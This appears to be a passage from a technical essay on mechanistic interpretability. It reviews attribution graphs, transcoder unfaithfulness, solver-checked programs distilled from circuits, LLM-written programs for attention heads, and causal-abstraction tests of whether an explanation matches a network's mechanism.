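Including attention makes graphs much larger, because where a head attends depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduced the number of heads involved by training the model to attend to fewer positions. On one short prompt, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attention part of the graph, while the same share took more than forty heads in the ordinary model.

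By default, the graph also omits inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining a confident wrong answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive.

### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test whether it also holds for the original model. They compute how the MLP outputs would change if a feature had a different activation, insert the changed outputs into the original model and observe the downstream effects.

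In one test, Haiku had to complete "36+59=". The graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning we would expect 92.

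When researchers test a graph by suppressing its features, part of the test is almost bound to succeed. Suppose the graph claims that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. With attention fixed, suppressing A nearly always weakens B, because the intervention acts through the same fixed weights that were used to compute the edge between them. The effects on C and the token are the informative results. In many tests, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and sometimes they had to push features well below zero to change the output.

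In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered all the effects correctly.

They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the two models' effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The squared difference between them was about 40 percent of the squared size of the effect, and it grew considerably over later layers. The tests are therefore better evidence for the rough direction of influence along short chains than for the size of effects many layers away.

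Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. This makes it less likely that the findings came from errors in Anthropic's code, but the re-implementations rely on the same assumptions as the original method.

### From one prompt to others

A graph for "36+59=" does not describe how the model answers "37+59=". One way to generalise is to read the weights between features, which are the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights never affect the output. They could interpret the weights when they considered only features active on a small domain, the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. However, these weights belong to the replacement model, which may have learned a different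 method from the original model's.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) how simplified models can mislead. They trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by clustering or by keeping fewer dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training set but less well on new kinds of structure, where some of the originals handled cases that their simplified versions got wrong.

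*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates a cause of such failures in transcoders. The model in the paper returns the absolute value of each number in a list. One list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5 percent of the transcoder's training data. A transcoder that worked like the model would need three active features for this list. The trained transcoder instead learned a single feature that detects the whole list and outputs it, which incurs a smaller penalty for active features. Its output for the repeated list is accurate, but it relies on having memorised the list, whereas the model computes each absolute value.

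The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the model, changing the first number affects only the first output, but with the memorising feature it affects all three. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the model's Jacobian, the memorising feature disappeared, at least in this toy problem.

The training penalty for cross-layer transcoders also encourages shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes to later layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have lengths that add up to 4. Computing a result early and writing it directly to late layers can therefore incur a smaller penalty, even if the model computes that result in stages.

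Suppose a model's first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. If all four inputs are binary, only four of the 16 combinations give "yes". A cross-layer transcoder could recognise these four at the first layer and write the final answer straight into the second. Its output would be correct on every possible input, but it would leave out the model's intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, found this kind of omission in a Boolean toy model. It also gives preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

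*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. Other features vary more between training runs and do not match the MLP's Jacobian. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close counterpart in a second training run. In one with a million features, only about 22,000 did, and these made up 14 percent of all activations. A graph built on the remaining features might look quite different if someone retrained the transcoder.

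They also built replacement models from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and training a small linear correction. These models reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but came closer to the original model's next-token probabilities. Reconstruction error is thus a poor guide to how well a replacement model reproduces the original model's predictions.

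*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses no trained replacement model. On subject-verb agreement tasks, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the final tests ran on the original model. Neurons are harder to label than transcoder features, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations mixed several unrelated meanings.

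## How is a circuit turned into a program, and what does the solver prove?

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but a program gives an answer for every input, so anyone can test it against the circuit on new inputs. Somani produced a short program for a bracket-counting circuit and verified that the two give the same answers on a bounded set of inputs. For a quote-closing circuit, the solver found an input on which the proposed program and the circuit disagreed. Hayes and colleagues produced a program for every attention head in four language models, but they tested these programs on sample text and proved nothing about other inputs.

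### A deliberately small language

Any behaviour on a finite set of inputs has a program, because a table that lists the right answer for each input is a program. Such a table would match the circuit perfectly and explain nothing. Somani therefore searches a small hand-made language with only a few building blocks: tests on single tokens, counters, toggles that flip between two states, threshold detectors and small state machines, which remember one of a few conditions and change it when they read certain tokens. A typical candidate fills the gaps in a template like this:

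```
state = start
for token in tokens:
    if test(token):
        state = change(state)
return answer(state)
```

In the program that counts brackets, `start` is 0, `test` checks for an opening bracket, `change` adds 1, and `answer` returns `]]` if the count is at least 2 and `]` otherwise. In the program that tracks whether a string is open, `test` checks for a quote mark and `change` switches the state between open and closed.

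A match is informative because the language is small. With 27 possible inputs and two possible answers for each, there are 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible behaviours. A language of 1,000 programs can reproduce at most 1,000 of them, so a circuit that behaved arbitrarily would almost never match one. However, the language may not contain the right program, and a failed search does not rule out programs outside it.

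The researcher also has to supply the domain, the possible answers and the templates. By choosing quote prompts, the researcher already assumes that the circuit has something to do with quotes, but not which rule it follows. Somani lists several candidate rules, including ones based on the type of the first quote, the type of the last quote, and whether the number of quotes is odd or even. Some of these rules give identical answers on every prompt with a single quote mark, so ordinary test prompts may not distinguish them.

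### Proposing and refuting

Researchers in program synthesis often search such a language with a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes it, one component proposes a program that is right on a few examples, and a solver then looks for any input in the whole domain on which the program is wrong. If no such input exists, the search ends. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, and the next program must also be right on that input.

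Suppose a circuit reads three tokens, each `"`, `'` or `x`, and outputs the type of the last quote mark, or "single" if there is none. The loop might run as follows.

| Round | Candidate program | Examples it had to fit | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always "double" | `" x x` | wrong on `' x x` |
| 2 | type of the first quote | `" x x` and `' x x` | wrong on `" ' x` |
| 3 | type of the last quote | all three | no disagreement on any of the 27 inputs |

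Three examples were enough to find the program, but the proof covers all 27 inputs. The second counterexample is a prompt that a person might not think to try.

According to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), the loop always ends with a correct program if the language is finite and contains one, but it may run forever if the language is infinite. Each counterexample eliminates at least the candidate that failed, so a finite language eventually runs out of wrong candidates. A finite set of inputs also limits the loop, because each new candidate fits all the earlier examples, so each counterexample must be a new input. With 27 inputs, there can be at most 27 counterexamples.

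Somani uses a simpler version. A program lists candidates from the templates, keeps those that fit a set of examples, and passes them to an SMT solver. To turn a candidate's loop into logic, one writes out a separate state for each token:

s₀ = start

sᵢ = change(sᵢ₋₁) if test(xᵢ) holds, otherwise sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁

The solver receives these lines along with the equations of the network that stands in for the circuit and the statement that the two answers differ. Writing out one state per token requires a fixed maximum length, so the proof covers only sequences up to that length. Somani suggests that counterexamples could one day extend the language automatically, but for now a person has to add any missing templates.

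### Two agreements and one domain

Somani first announced the surrogate method as *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026). The method replaces the circuit with a ReLU surrogate that a solver can handle, and then needs two checks. The first runs the surrogate and the circuit on the same inputs and compares their answers, and the second uses the solver to compare the program with the surrogate. If both checks find exact agreement, the conclusion that the program matches the circuit holds only for inputs that both checks cover.

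If someone tests the surrogate only on a sample of inputs, the guarantee covers only that sample, even if the solver's proof is complete. Suppose the domain is the 88,452 sequences of 5 to 10 tokens over three symbols, and the surrogate matches the circuit on 10,000 of these, drawn at random. At 95 percent confidence, it could still fail to match on up to about 25 sequences. The solver can't find these mismatches because its equations describe only the surrogate.

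The surrogate and the solver add no certainty to the claim that a program and a circuit give the same answers. Anyone who has run the circuit on every input in the domain, or on a sample, could compare the program with the circuit on those same inputs and reach the same conclusion without the surrogate. The surrogate and the solver would add certainty if someone could prove that the surrogate matches the circuit *without* running every input, but training a surrogate does not provide that proof.

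Solvers are more useful for continuous ranges, but a proof about a surrogate over such a range doesn't prove the same claim about the circuit if the two are known to match only at separate points. For example, x and x² agree at 0 and 1, but at 0.5 they give 0.5 and 0.25. To prove such claims about the circuit itself, Somani trains models with components that a solver can handle.

### One program verified, one refuted

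Somani tried the surrogate method on two behaviours derived from the circuits that Gao and colleagues released. In the bracket task, a model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. The search found a compact program that matched both the circuit and the surrogate on every input in the domain, and the solver proved the program equivalent to the surrogate.

The proof doesn't cover longer lists, where there is good reason to expect errors. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head in their bracket circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far, instead of counting the brackets. A second head checks whether the average is high enough. As a list gets longer, the same brackets produce a lower average.

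Some made-up numbers show how such a circuit could still match a counter on a bounded domain. Suppose flat lists contain one opening bracket and nested lists two, and the circuit outputs `]]` when opening brackets make up more than 18 percent of the tokens. For sequences of 6 to 10 tokens, the share is at most 17 percent in flat lists and at least 20 percent in nested ones, so the circuit always matches a program that counts to two. At 12 tokens, the share in a nested list falls to 17 percent, so the circuit outputs `]` while the program still outputs `]]`.

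Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from their reading of the circuit and then observed it in the full model, which often closed long nested lists wrongly. The same method also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A verified counting program, taken as a description of the model on all lists, would predict the right bracket in cases where the model produces the wrong one. It is a separate question whether a counter describes the mechanism of a circuit that averages, even where their answers agree.

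In the quote task, the proposed program was right on all the examples used to fit or select it. The solver then returned a sequence of three tokens:

`!`   `"`   `!`

The program output "double", while the circuit and the surrogate both output "single". The counterexample is therefore a real mismatch between the program and the circuit, not a result of a poorly fitted surrogate. Somani reports that no program in the template family matched the circuit over the whole domain.

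The sequence contains one double quote mark, so a Python programmer would expect another double quote to close it. The program output a double quote, but the circuit output a single quote. The solver checks only whether the program and the circuit agree, not which answer is correct, and an explanation of a circuit has to reproduce the circuit's mistakes as well.

Somani doesn't say why the circuit behaved this way, but one possible reason is that Gao and colleagues found their quote circuit on strings that opened with `("` or `('`. A bare `"` is a different token, and the neuron that detects opening quotes may not respond to it. If so, one could restrict the domain to the tokens used to select the circuit, or complicate the program with a rule for bare quotes.

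### Letting a language model write the program

Hayes and colleagues replaced the small language with ordinary Python, and the search with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded each attention head's weights on TinyStories, a set of simple stories. They summarised the strongest 2.5 percent of these weights in a prompt and asked Claude for a function that takes a sentence and returns the head's attention pattern. They then showed Claude the sentences on which its function did best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept the better version.

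This revision works like one round of the solver's loop, with the worst sentences as counterexamples. But those sentences come only from the sample, so a good score doesn't rule out a bad failure on sentences outside it. The advantage is scale, as the method produced 1,664 programs for about $150, one for each attention head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

To score a program, they compared its attention pattern Â with the head's real pattern A on held-out stories:

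overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

The sums run over all pairs of tokens. If a head puts 80 percent of its attention on one token and 20 percent on another, and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent. In general, if a share m of the attention falls on the same tokens in both patterns, the overlap is m/(2 − m). An overlap of 69 percent, the average for GPT-2, means that the program puts about 18 percent of the attention on the wrong tokens.

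The averages depend on which program one counts. A head's "own" program is the one that the language model wrote for it. The "best" program is the one with the highest overlap among all the programs for that model's heads. The paper's main text and its appendix give different averages for the best programs:

| Model | Heads | Own program | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
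| GPT-2 | 144 | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 74% | 67% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not measured | 79% | not given |

For 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. Only one of TinyLlama's 704 heads did best with its own program, which is what one would expect if the best program were picked at random. The language model that wrote the programs produced many general patterns, such as "attend to the first token", and a search over all of them found one that fitted. The high scores therefore don't show that the model worked out what each head does. A program can still describe a head well, but its score is the only evidence that it does.

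To test whether the programs capture what matters for the model's predictions, Hayes and colleagues inserted them into the running network. Each program replaces only a head's attention pattern, which determines the tokens the head copies from. The head's own weights still determine what information it copies. The researchers replaced the heads with the highest overlap first, so the first 25 percent are the easiest to imitate. With those heads replaced, the lowest average rise in perplexity they report is 16 percent, on the same kind of stories they had used to write the programs. This means the model gives the correct next token about 14 percent less probability, on a geometric average.

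Whether a 16 percent rise in perplexity is small depends on how much deleting the same heads would raise it. Deletion raised perplexity more than replacement did in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think that many of the heads that are easiest to replace are attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token and contribute little to the output. A program can safely replace a head like that without capturing anything important.

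Not every program would have passed, though. Giving heads programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads. Attending to the wrong tokens can evidently do far more damage than contributing nothing, so a program meant to explain a head is tested harder by comparison with deleting the head than by comparison with a program from the wrong category.

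Results on six question-answering benchmarks are similar. Scores held up until 30 to 40 percent of the heads had been replaced, but deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark used 200 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a sampling error of about ±7 points, and small losses could easily go unnoticed.

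A solver would struggle to check these programs even on a small domain, because the language model could use the full Python language and the text-analysis libraries spaCy and NLTK. When a program uses spaCy to parse a sentence, another trained neural network typically does the parsing. The Python code may be short and readable, but part of the computation then happens in a model that nobody has explained.

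### Programs for whole networks

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers linked transformers to programs well before these experiments. RASP, a programming language from 2021, has basic operations that mirror attention and MLP layers. Tracr (2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, producing networks whose algorithms are known in advance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes later work in which researchers trained a model to recover the programs from Tracr's weights. Transformer Programs (2023) are transformers restricted during training so that they can be converted directly into code.

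Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS in 2024. It works on recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry an internal state forward. MIPS converts the state into whole numbers, extracts a state machine, and searches for short Python formulas that reproduce the machine's behaviour. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. Zhang and colleagues achieved comparable results with a transformer, but they had to design an architecture in which every internal quantity is a separate number.

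Ordinary transformers are harder to turn into readable programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts with an exact translation. It proves that any transformer built like GPT-2 has an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP, as long as its normalisation layers act as fixed linear functions. But the program can be very long. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, it had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

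After pruning, both programs had three lines. They average over all the tokens to get each character's share, then output the character with the largest share. But the theorem covers only the full translation, which nobody could read. The pruned programs have only been tested. Huang and colleagues accept a pruned program if it reproduces all of the model's scored predictions on at least 90 percent of randomly sampled inputs.

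The method worked best on models that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. On formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets), it succeeded for 9 of the 14 models with this ability and for none of the 3 without it. Huang and colleagues argue that the others may rely on heuristics for which no short program exists. All these models were small and trained on a single task, and the researchers think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program.

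### Formulas instead of code

Some components do arithmetic rather than follow steps, and for these a formula may be more natural than a program. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software package that records a component's inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them. The search, called symbolic regression, repeatedly mutates and combines candidate formulas, balancing accuracy against length.

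To apply the search to the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, Tan and colleagues first made the problem smaller by compressing each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. They then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 0.44, and replacing four raised it by up to 3 points. At most settings, keeping the original layer but compressing its input and output in the same way raised perplexity about as much, so most of the increase came from the compression rather than the formulas.

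SymTorch also fitted formulas to Llama-3.2-1B's answers to arithmetic questions. When the model had to count the ones in a string of six binary digits, the selected formula used only the first four. If the formula were exact, changing the last two digits would never change the model's answer. This is easy to test by running the model, and one changed answer would show that the formula is not exact. Proofs would be harder because SymTorch's formulas can contain sines and exponentials, which cause SMT solvers the same difficulties as the exponentials in attention.

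## If the program gives the same answers, does it describe how the model works?

A program can give the same answers as a model on every input and still work differently. Both of these functions take four bits:

```
def by_pairs(a, b, c, d):
    left = (a == b)
    right = (c == d)
    return left == right

def by_count(a, b, c, d):
    total = a + b + c + d
    return total % 2 == 0
```

`by_pairs` checks whether the bits in each pair are equal and then whether the two results agree. `by_count` counts the ones and checks whether their number is even. Both return the same answer on all 16 inputs. If a network gives these answers too, a solver can prove that it agrees with both functions. Comparing inputs and outputs on this domain can't show which function the network resembles, so researchers have to look inside it.

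### Swapping values inside the network

Causal abstraction is a definition of what it means for a network to work like a program. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In the simplest version, researchers assign each variable in the program its own group of neurons, with a map that translates the neurons' values into the variable's value. They then overwrite some of the neurons and check whether the program predicts the effect:

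τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the program. Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i, such as fixing two neurons at certain values, and Run gives the resulting values of all the parts. τ translates network states into program states, and ω translates interventions on neurons into interventions on variables. The program is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention in an agreed set, intervening in the network and translating the resulting state gives the same program state as translating the intervention and applying it to the program.

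Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of a ReLU network that works like `by_pairs`. A simplified version is:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c)

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

The network answers "true" if y is 0. The map sets `left` to true if h₁ = h₂, and `right` to true if h₃ = h₄. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, all four hidden neurons are 0, so y is 0 and the answer is "true".

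Now suppose we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, which are 1 and 0. Then y becomes 1, and the network outputs "false". In the program, the same swap makes `left` false while `right` stays true, so the program also returns "false". Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. There are 16 inputs to run and 16 to copy from, so each variable has 256 possible swaps, and the network and the program give the same answer on all of them.

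The other program fails. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both set all four hidden neurons to 0, but their totals are 0 and 4, so no map can recover `total` from these neurons.

Even an exact abstraction holds only on its domain. On the input 2, 0, 1, 0, y is 1 and the network answers "false", but `by_pairs` returns "true" because neither pair is equal. The network compares the sizes of the two differences, which is equivalent to `by_pairs` only when the inputs are bits.

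Larger networks have too many possible swaps to test them all, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of sampled swaps after which the network's output matches the program's prediction.

### Mechanisms along a chain

Exact abstractions compose. If H is an abstraction of the network L, and a shorter program P is an abstraction of H, then

τ₂(τ₁(Run(Lᵢ))) = τ₂(Run(H_ω₁(i))) = Run(P_ω₂(ω₁(i)))

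so P is an abstraction of L, for all interventions that both pairs of maps cover. Approximate abstractions also compose, and their failure rates add like disagreement rates, provided that the second rate comes from the interventions that the first map produces.

If any step in the pipeline is checked only by comparing answers, the pipeline can't guarantee that the program describes how the model works. For example, Somani's surrogate need not share the circuit's internal steps, so even a perfect match between the program's variables and the surrogate's neurons would be no evidence about the circuit's neurons.

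Researchers could instead test the quote program directly on the circuit. They would run the circuit on a string that opens with a double quote, but replace its attention head's output with the head's output on a string that opens with a single quote. If the head's output plays the role of the program's variable `opener`, the circuit should now close the string with a single quote.

### Testing every step

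Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the final outputs after a swap, so it doesn't directly test whether the program's intermediate values match the network's. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter standard based on abstract interpretation, a method of analysing programs by replacing exact values with simpler ones, such as "positive" for 7. They divide the network and the program into the same number of steps. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

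| Axiom | What runs | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | the program, from the input up to some step | the network's translated state at that step |
| Component equivalence | one step of the program, starting from the network's translated state | the network's translated state after that step |
| Prefix replaceability | the program up to some step, then the network | the network's normal output |
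| Component replaceability | the network, with one step replaced by the program's | the network's normal output |

Each axiom may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs, which researchers estimate from a sample. Testing each component separately isn't enough, because errors from earlier steps don't reach later ones in those tests. Testing surrogates one block at a time has the same problem.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a logical formula with ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", over up to five variables. The model has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76 percent of test formulas.

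Their explanation is a program with three steps. The first layer reads the formula as a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against different assignments (there are 32 in total). The model then answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

On the test formulas, the clauses the program read always matched those decoded from the first layer, ignoring the order within a clause. But when the researchers put the program's clauses back into the network, up to 4.2 percent of its answers changed. The real activations evidently contained information that the list of clauses left out.

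For the 34 neurons, they compared two descriptions. In the simple one, a neuron is active if the formula is true under any of a few assignments. The other describes each neuron with a small decision tree, which can also express that some assignments make the neuron less active. These are the error rates, as upper limits at 95 percent confidence:

| | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
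| Predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes when the program replaces the steps so far | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The description that predicted the neurons less accurately preserved the answer better, so someone who compared only answers would have chosen the less accurate account of the mechanism. A pattern counts as wrong if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong, so neither description is as poor as the first row might suggest.

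The second row also depends on a favorable choice of value for active neurons. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when inserting the program's results into the network. Without this boost, the answer changed on up to 13.5 percent of formulas for the simple description and 24.9 percent for the decision trees.

Results can also depend on how finely researchers compare internal values. Palumbo and colleagues checked an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation passed perfectly when they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but it failed completely on the second step when they instead rounded that step's values to one decimal place.

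### Looking for steps that a specification prescribes

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and look for its steps in a trained network. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), did this for adding 1 to a binary number. They took the algorithm from B-RASP, a version of the RASP language in which every value is true or false. It computes each output bit in three steps:

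1. Retrieve the input bit at the same position.
2. Compute the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right are 1.
3. Output the XOR of the bit and the carry.

To turn 1011 into 1100, for example, the second position combines a bit of 0 with a carry of 1, which gives 1.

Lu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task and searched for each variable with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of a layer's activations so that one direction holds the variable. They trained each rotation on 2,000 pairs of inputs and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. For 16-bit numbers, accuracy was 0.98 for the retrieved bit, 0.96 for the carry and 0.97 for the output. The best locations were the first attention layer, the first MLP layer and the second MLP layer, as the algorithm predicts. When the researchers replaced XOR with AND or OR in the specification, accuracy for the output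 fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. An untrained network scored about 0.5 on every variable.

They also show that information can be present without the network using it in the expected way. Simple classifiers could read each variable from the activations with at least 97 percent accuracy. But swapping values along the directions these classifiers used gave an interchange accuracy of only 0.68 to 0.82.

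The high scores for the bit and the carry are the most informative. The output's score in the last layer adds little, because any network that answers correctly has to encode its answer there. One low score is hard to reconcile with the others. If two inputs have the same carry, swapping the retrieved bit also swaps the output. For random 16-bit numbers, the carries match in about 92 percent of pairs, averaged over positions. Swaps in the first attention layer should therefore change the output correctly about nine times in ten, but Lu and colleagues report a score of 0.52 for the output there. Without an explanation for this gap, the low scores, including those from the controls, are weaker evidence than they appear.

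### Too many explanations that pass

Even a successful test of the mechanism may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search through most of the possible explanations. One network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits, each of which gave every correct answer on its own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

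They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could act as their variables. XOR has many algorithms, and two of them, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", can give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Both algorithms they tried could be mapped onto neurons in ways that passed every interchange test, with 159 such mappings in total.

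As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently, but a model the size of GPT-2 also has redundant routes.

A more basic objection concerns the map. Consider a third function:

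```
def by_answer(a, b, c, d):
    left = (a == b)
    answer = ((a == b) == (c == d))
    return answer
```

`by_answer` never uses `left` and has no variable `right`. But a map can define `right` as `left == answer`, which gives the correct value on all 16 inputs. Overwriting `left` has no effect on the answer, so imitating `by_pairs` requires an intervention that also changes how the function computes `answer`. If such interventions are allowed, `by_answer` implements `by_pairs`.

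*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important is that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input. The map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself. It can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce new activations that make the network give the predicted output.

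Their experiments suggest that such maps can be found in practice. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models on the IOI task, where the model has to name the right person. Even models with random weights, which can't do the task, reached an interchange accuracy of about 100 percent, so an interchange score means little unless we also know how powerful the map was.

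### Three replies

One reply is to restrict the map. Lu and colleagues allowed only one direction per variable, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps tracked a model's performance during training much more closely than non-linear ones. A restriction can also distinguish explanations that swaps alone can't. Suppose x is always positive and a network stores 1/x, but someone explains it as storing x. Swapping the stored value between inputs has the same effect under both explanations. Palumbo and colleagues point out that their axioms can distinguish the two if the translations have to be linear.

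The restriction is hard to justify. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, and a linear map would miss such variables. They knew of no case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though one may exist. A claim about mechanism should therefore specify the permitted maps as part of the relation, just as a claim about a circuit has to specify the ablation. If the map is a neural network, readers also need to know how much of the computation happens in the map.

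Another reply is to test the map on new interventions. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its accuracy was low. The same kind of map did well on unseen prompts when the names could overlap, so the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. Held-out tests can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but they give the same kind of evidence as any other sample.

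Finally, one can accept that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations both predict what happens when someone overwrites a certain neuron, either will do for that purpose, but they can still disagree about interventions nobody has tried. In these experiments, choosing the smallest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

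### Which uses need the mechanism?

How much agreement an explanation needs depends on what people want to do with it.

| Use | Agreement needed |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's answers on the declared domain | behaviour |
| Prove that those answers have some property | behaviour |
| Run the program instead of the model | behaviour |
| Predict the effect of changing something inside the model | mechanism, for changes of that kind |
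| Monitor an intermediate step while the model runs | internal values that match the program's |
| Claim that the model uses one method and not another | mechanism, with the alternatives ruled out |

For the first three uses, `by_pairs` and `by_count` are equally good descriptions of any network that gives the same answers as they do. If a solver proves that a program never closes a double-quoted string with a single quote, and the model gives the same answers as the program on the declared domain, then the model never makes this mistake there either, however it keeps track of the quote.

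An engineer who wants to edit the model needs more than a program that gives the same answers. In the ReLU network above, `by_pairs` predicts what happens if someone overwrites h₁ and h₂, and `by_count` doesn't. `by_pairs` doesn't have to be the only possible description, as long as it predicts the effects of the engineer's edits. But anyone who claims that the model compares pairs *rather than* counting has to rule out counting, which is possible in this network only because the hidden neurons don't contain the total.

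People also want explanations to predict what a model will do on new kinds of input or after further training. Geiger and colleagues argue that this is the main reason to care about mechanism, since researchers observe only a small part of a model's behaviour. A correct account of the mechanism can suggest where the model will fail. For example, Gao and colleagues saw that a circuit averages instead of counting, and predicted errors on long lists. But a correct account can't guarantee such predictions, because a network that matches `by_pairs` exactly on bits can differ from it when the inputs include a 2.

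## Can a guarantee survive translation into ordinary language?

A solver can compare a program with a circuit because each gives a definite answer for every input. But before anyone can check an English sentence, someone has to decide what it predicts, and readers may decide differently. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" can include or exclude the two end years, depending on the context. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and remark that explanations in natural language often need explanations of their own.

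### Two summaries of the quote program

Here are two English summaries of the quote-closing program:

- Precise summary: "It matches the last `("` or `('` in the text, and uses a single quote if there is none."
- Loose summary: "It closes a string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it."

Most people would probably write the loose summary, and OpenAI's account of the circuit is similar. The table shows what the program returns and what a reader of each summary would expect.

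| Text so far | Program | Precise summary | Loose summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print("hi` | double | double | double |
| `x = "hi` | single | single | double |
| `print("a", 'b` | double | double | single |
| `print("f('a` | single | single | double |

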